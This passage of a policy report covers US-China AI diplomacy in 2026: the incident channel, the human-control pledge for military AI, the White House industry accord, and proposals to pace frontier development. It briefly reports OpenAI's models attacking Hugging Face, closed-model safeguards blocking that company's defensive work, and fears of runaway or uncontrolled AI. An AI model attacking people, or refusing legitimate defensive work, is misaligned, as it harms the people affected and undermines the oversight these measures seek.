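The September dialogue and incident channel are confidence-building measures that require little of either side. The dialogue is for exchanging views on "risks and benefits", and Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz adds that nobody has explained what each side would have to tell the other. If the two governments use it, the channel could still, like the 1963 hotline, prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, such as one government mistaking a runaway model for a deliberate attack.

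The Shenzhen understanding is closer to a limit on use. It covers much more than the 2024 promise, but its boundary is less clear. Bessent described it in two ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the first version, humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, narrower version, no "major military operation" would begin without a human. The second version would not cover a drone that picks its own target in a small engagement, which is where armed forces are under most pressure to remove people. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

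None of these steps slows AI down, and the Trump administration has repeatedly rejected doing so. "We can't pause," Bessent said in September, because "the Chinese won't pause." On the morning of his summit with Xi, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi called for keeping AI under human control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed the new dialogue but warned that it must not "drift toward global governance". In Shenzhen, Trump again argued that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi repeated his call for human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Three days before that meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres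 abroad.

The administration also preferred promises to rules at home. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that Trump called "morally binding". It provides for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Basu (2026) notes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the accord also refers vaguely to future laws, which keeps stricter rules possible. Sacks treated the accord as an achievement in itself, while Amodei called it "a start".

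Before the Beijing summit, The Economist described three levels of cooperation. Governments could talk about their plans, agree on ways to test models without sharing results, or share results and let someone verify them. By December 2026 they had reached only the first. Outside these talks, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy, and promotes it to poorer countries as a way to share AI. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology.

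### Proposals to go further

The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, published its report shortly before the September talks. It argued that Washington and Beijing could discuss slowing down without trusting each other, as long as both understood what losing control of AI could do to them. China's leaders might worry about a rogue system from an American company that had rushed a release, since national chaos could threaten the Communist Party's rule. The report proposed five results for the talks, and two months later the governments had achieved about one and a half of them.

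| Proposal | What the governments had announced by late November |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | An incident channel |
| A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" | Nothing; even "incident" has no public definition |
| A regular working group on pacing | A regular dialogue, but on risks and benefits in general |
| A joint declaration that research on aligning and controlling AI should be public | Nothing |
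| A joint presidential statement on the danger of losing control | Nothing; the presidents made separate and conflicting remarks |

The definition is probably the most useful missing piece. Before the talks, China's state broadcaster had asked for a distinction between genuine security threats and "merely technological competition". It also demanded that Washington first prove that any rules bind American companies. According to the report, they partly do, since the government had already delayed American models, state attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require outside audits from 2028. A definition would also help during a plateau, when officials might otherwise treat every new Chinese product as evidence of a secret breakthrough.

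The think tank supports publishing safety research even without China's cooperation. If only American laboratories published their methods for controlling AI, Chinese models might still become safer, which would benefit Americans. But as Ding told The Economist when discussing tests, data used to monitor safety is hard to separate from information that helps developers build better systems.

AI companies have put forward bolder plans. At the Security Council in September, Amodei suggested starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify each other's promises, and finally a global alert system. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, turned to American law and set out five principles:

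- risk assessments;
- testing and outside audits;
- evaluators embedded in AI companies;
- speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement;
- pacing of the frontier.

The speed limits could include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company used a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases. Amodei calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export controls. China would therefore have to cooperate without the easing of controls it has sought since Geneva, although it accepted the September dialogue on similar terms.

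On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits tied to how far AI surpasses people, similar to those of their colleague Jakub Pachocki. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) note that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. However, Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks.

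Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but that the rules would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use. A law that applied only to frontier developers would avoid much of this problem but miss some of the danger, because people can download smaller models and remove their safeguards.

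Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticised Amodei's September essay from the opposite direction. Karpf, who studies technology and politics, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubted that the company winning the race should decide its speed. The November plan partly meets this objection, since it would put the limits in law and give the government power to enforce them. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, complained to the Security Council that when OpenAI's models attacked his company, the safeguards on closed American models stopped his team from using them for defence, so it used an openly available Chinese model instead.

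A plateau would change the relative strength of Sacks's and Amodei's arguments. If each new model were only slightly better than the last, companies would lose little by waiting 90 days and would have less reason to oppose the requirement. But audits would cost as much as before while the danger they guarded against seemed smaller, and an adoption race would produce more of the small models that Sacks thinks the rules cannot handle.
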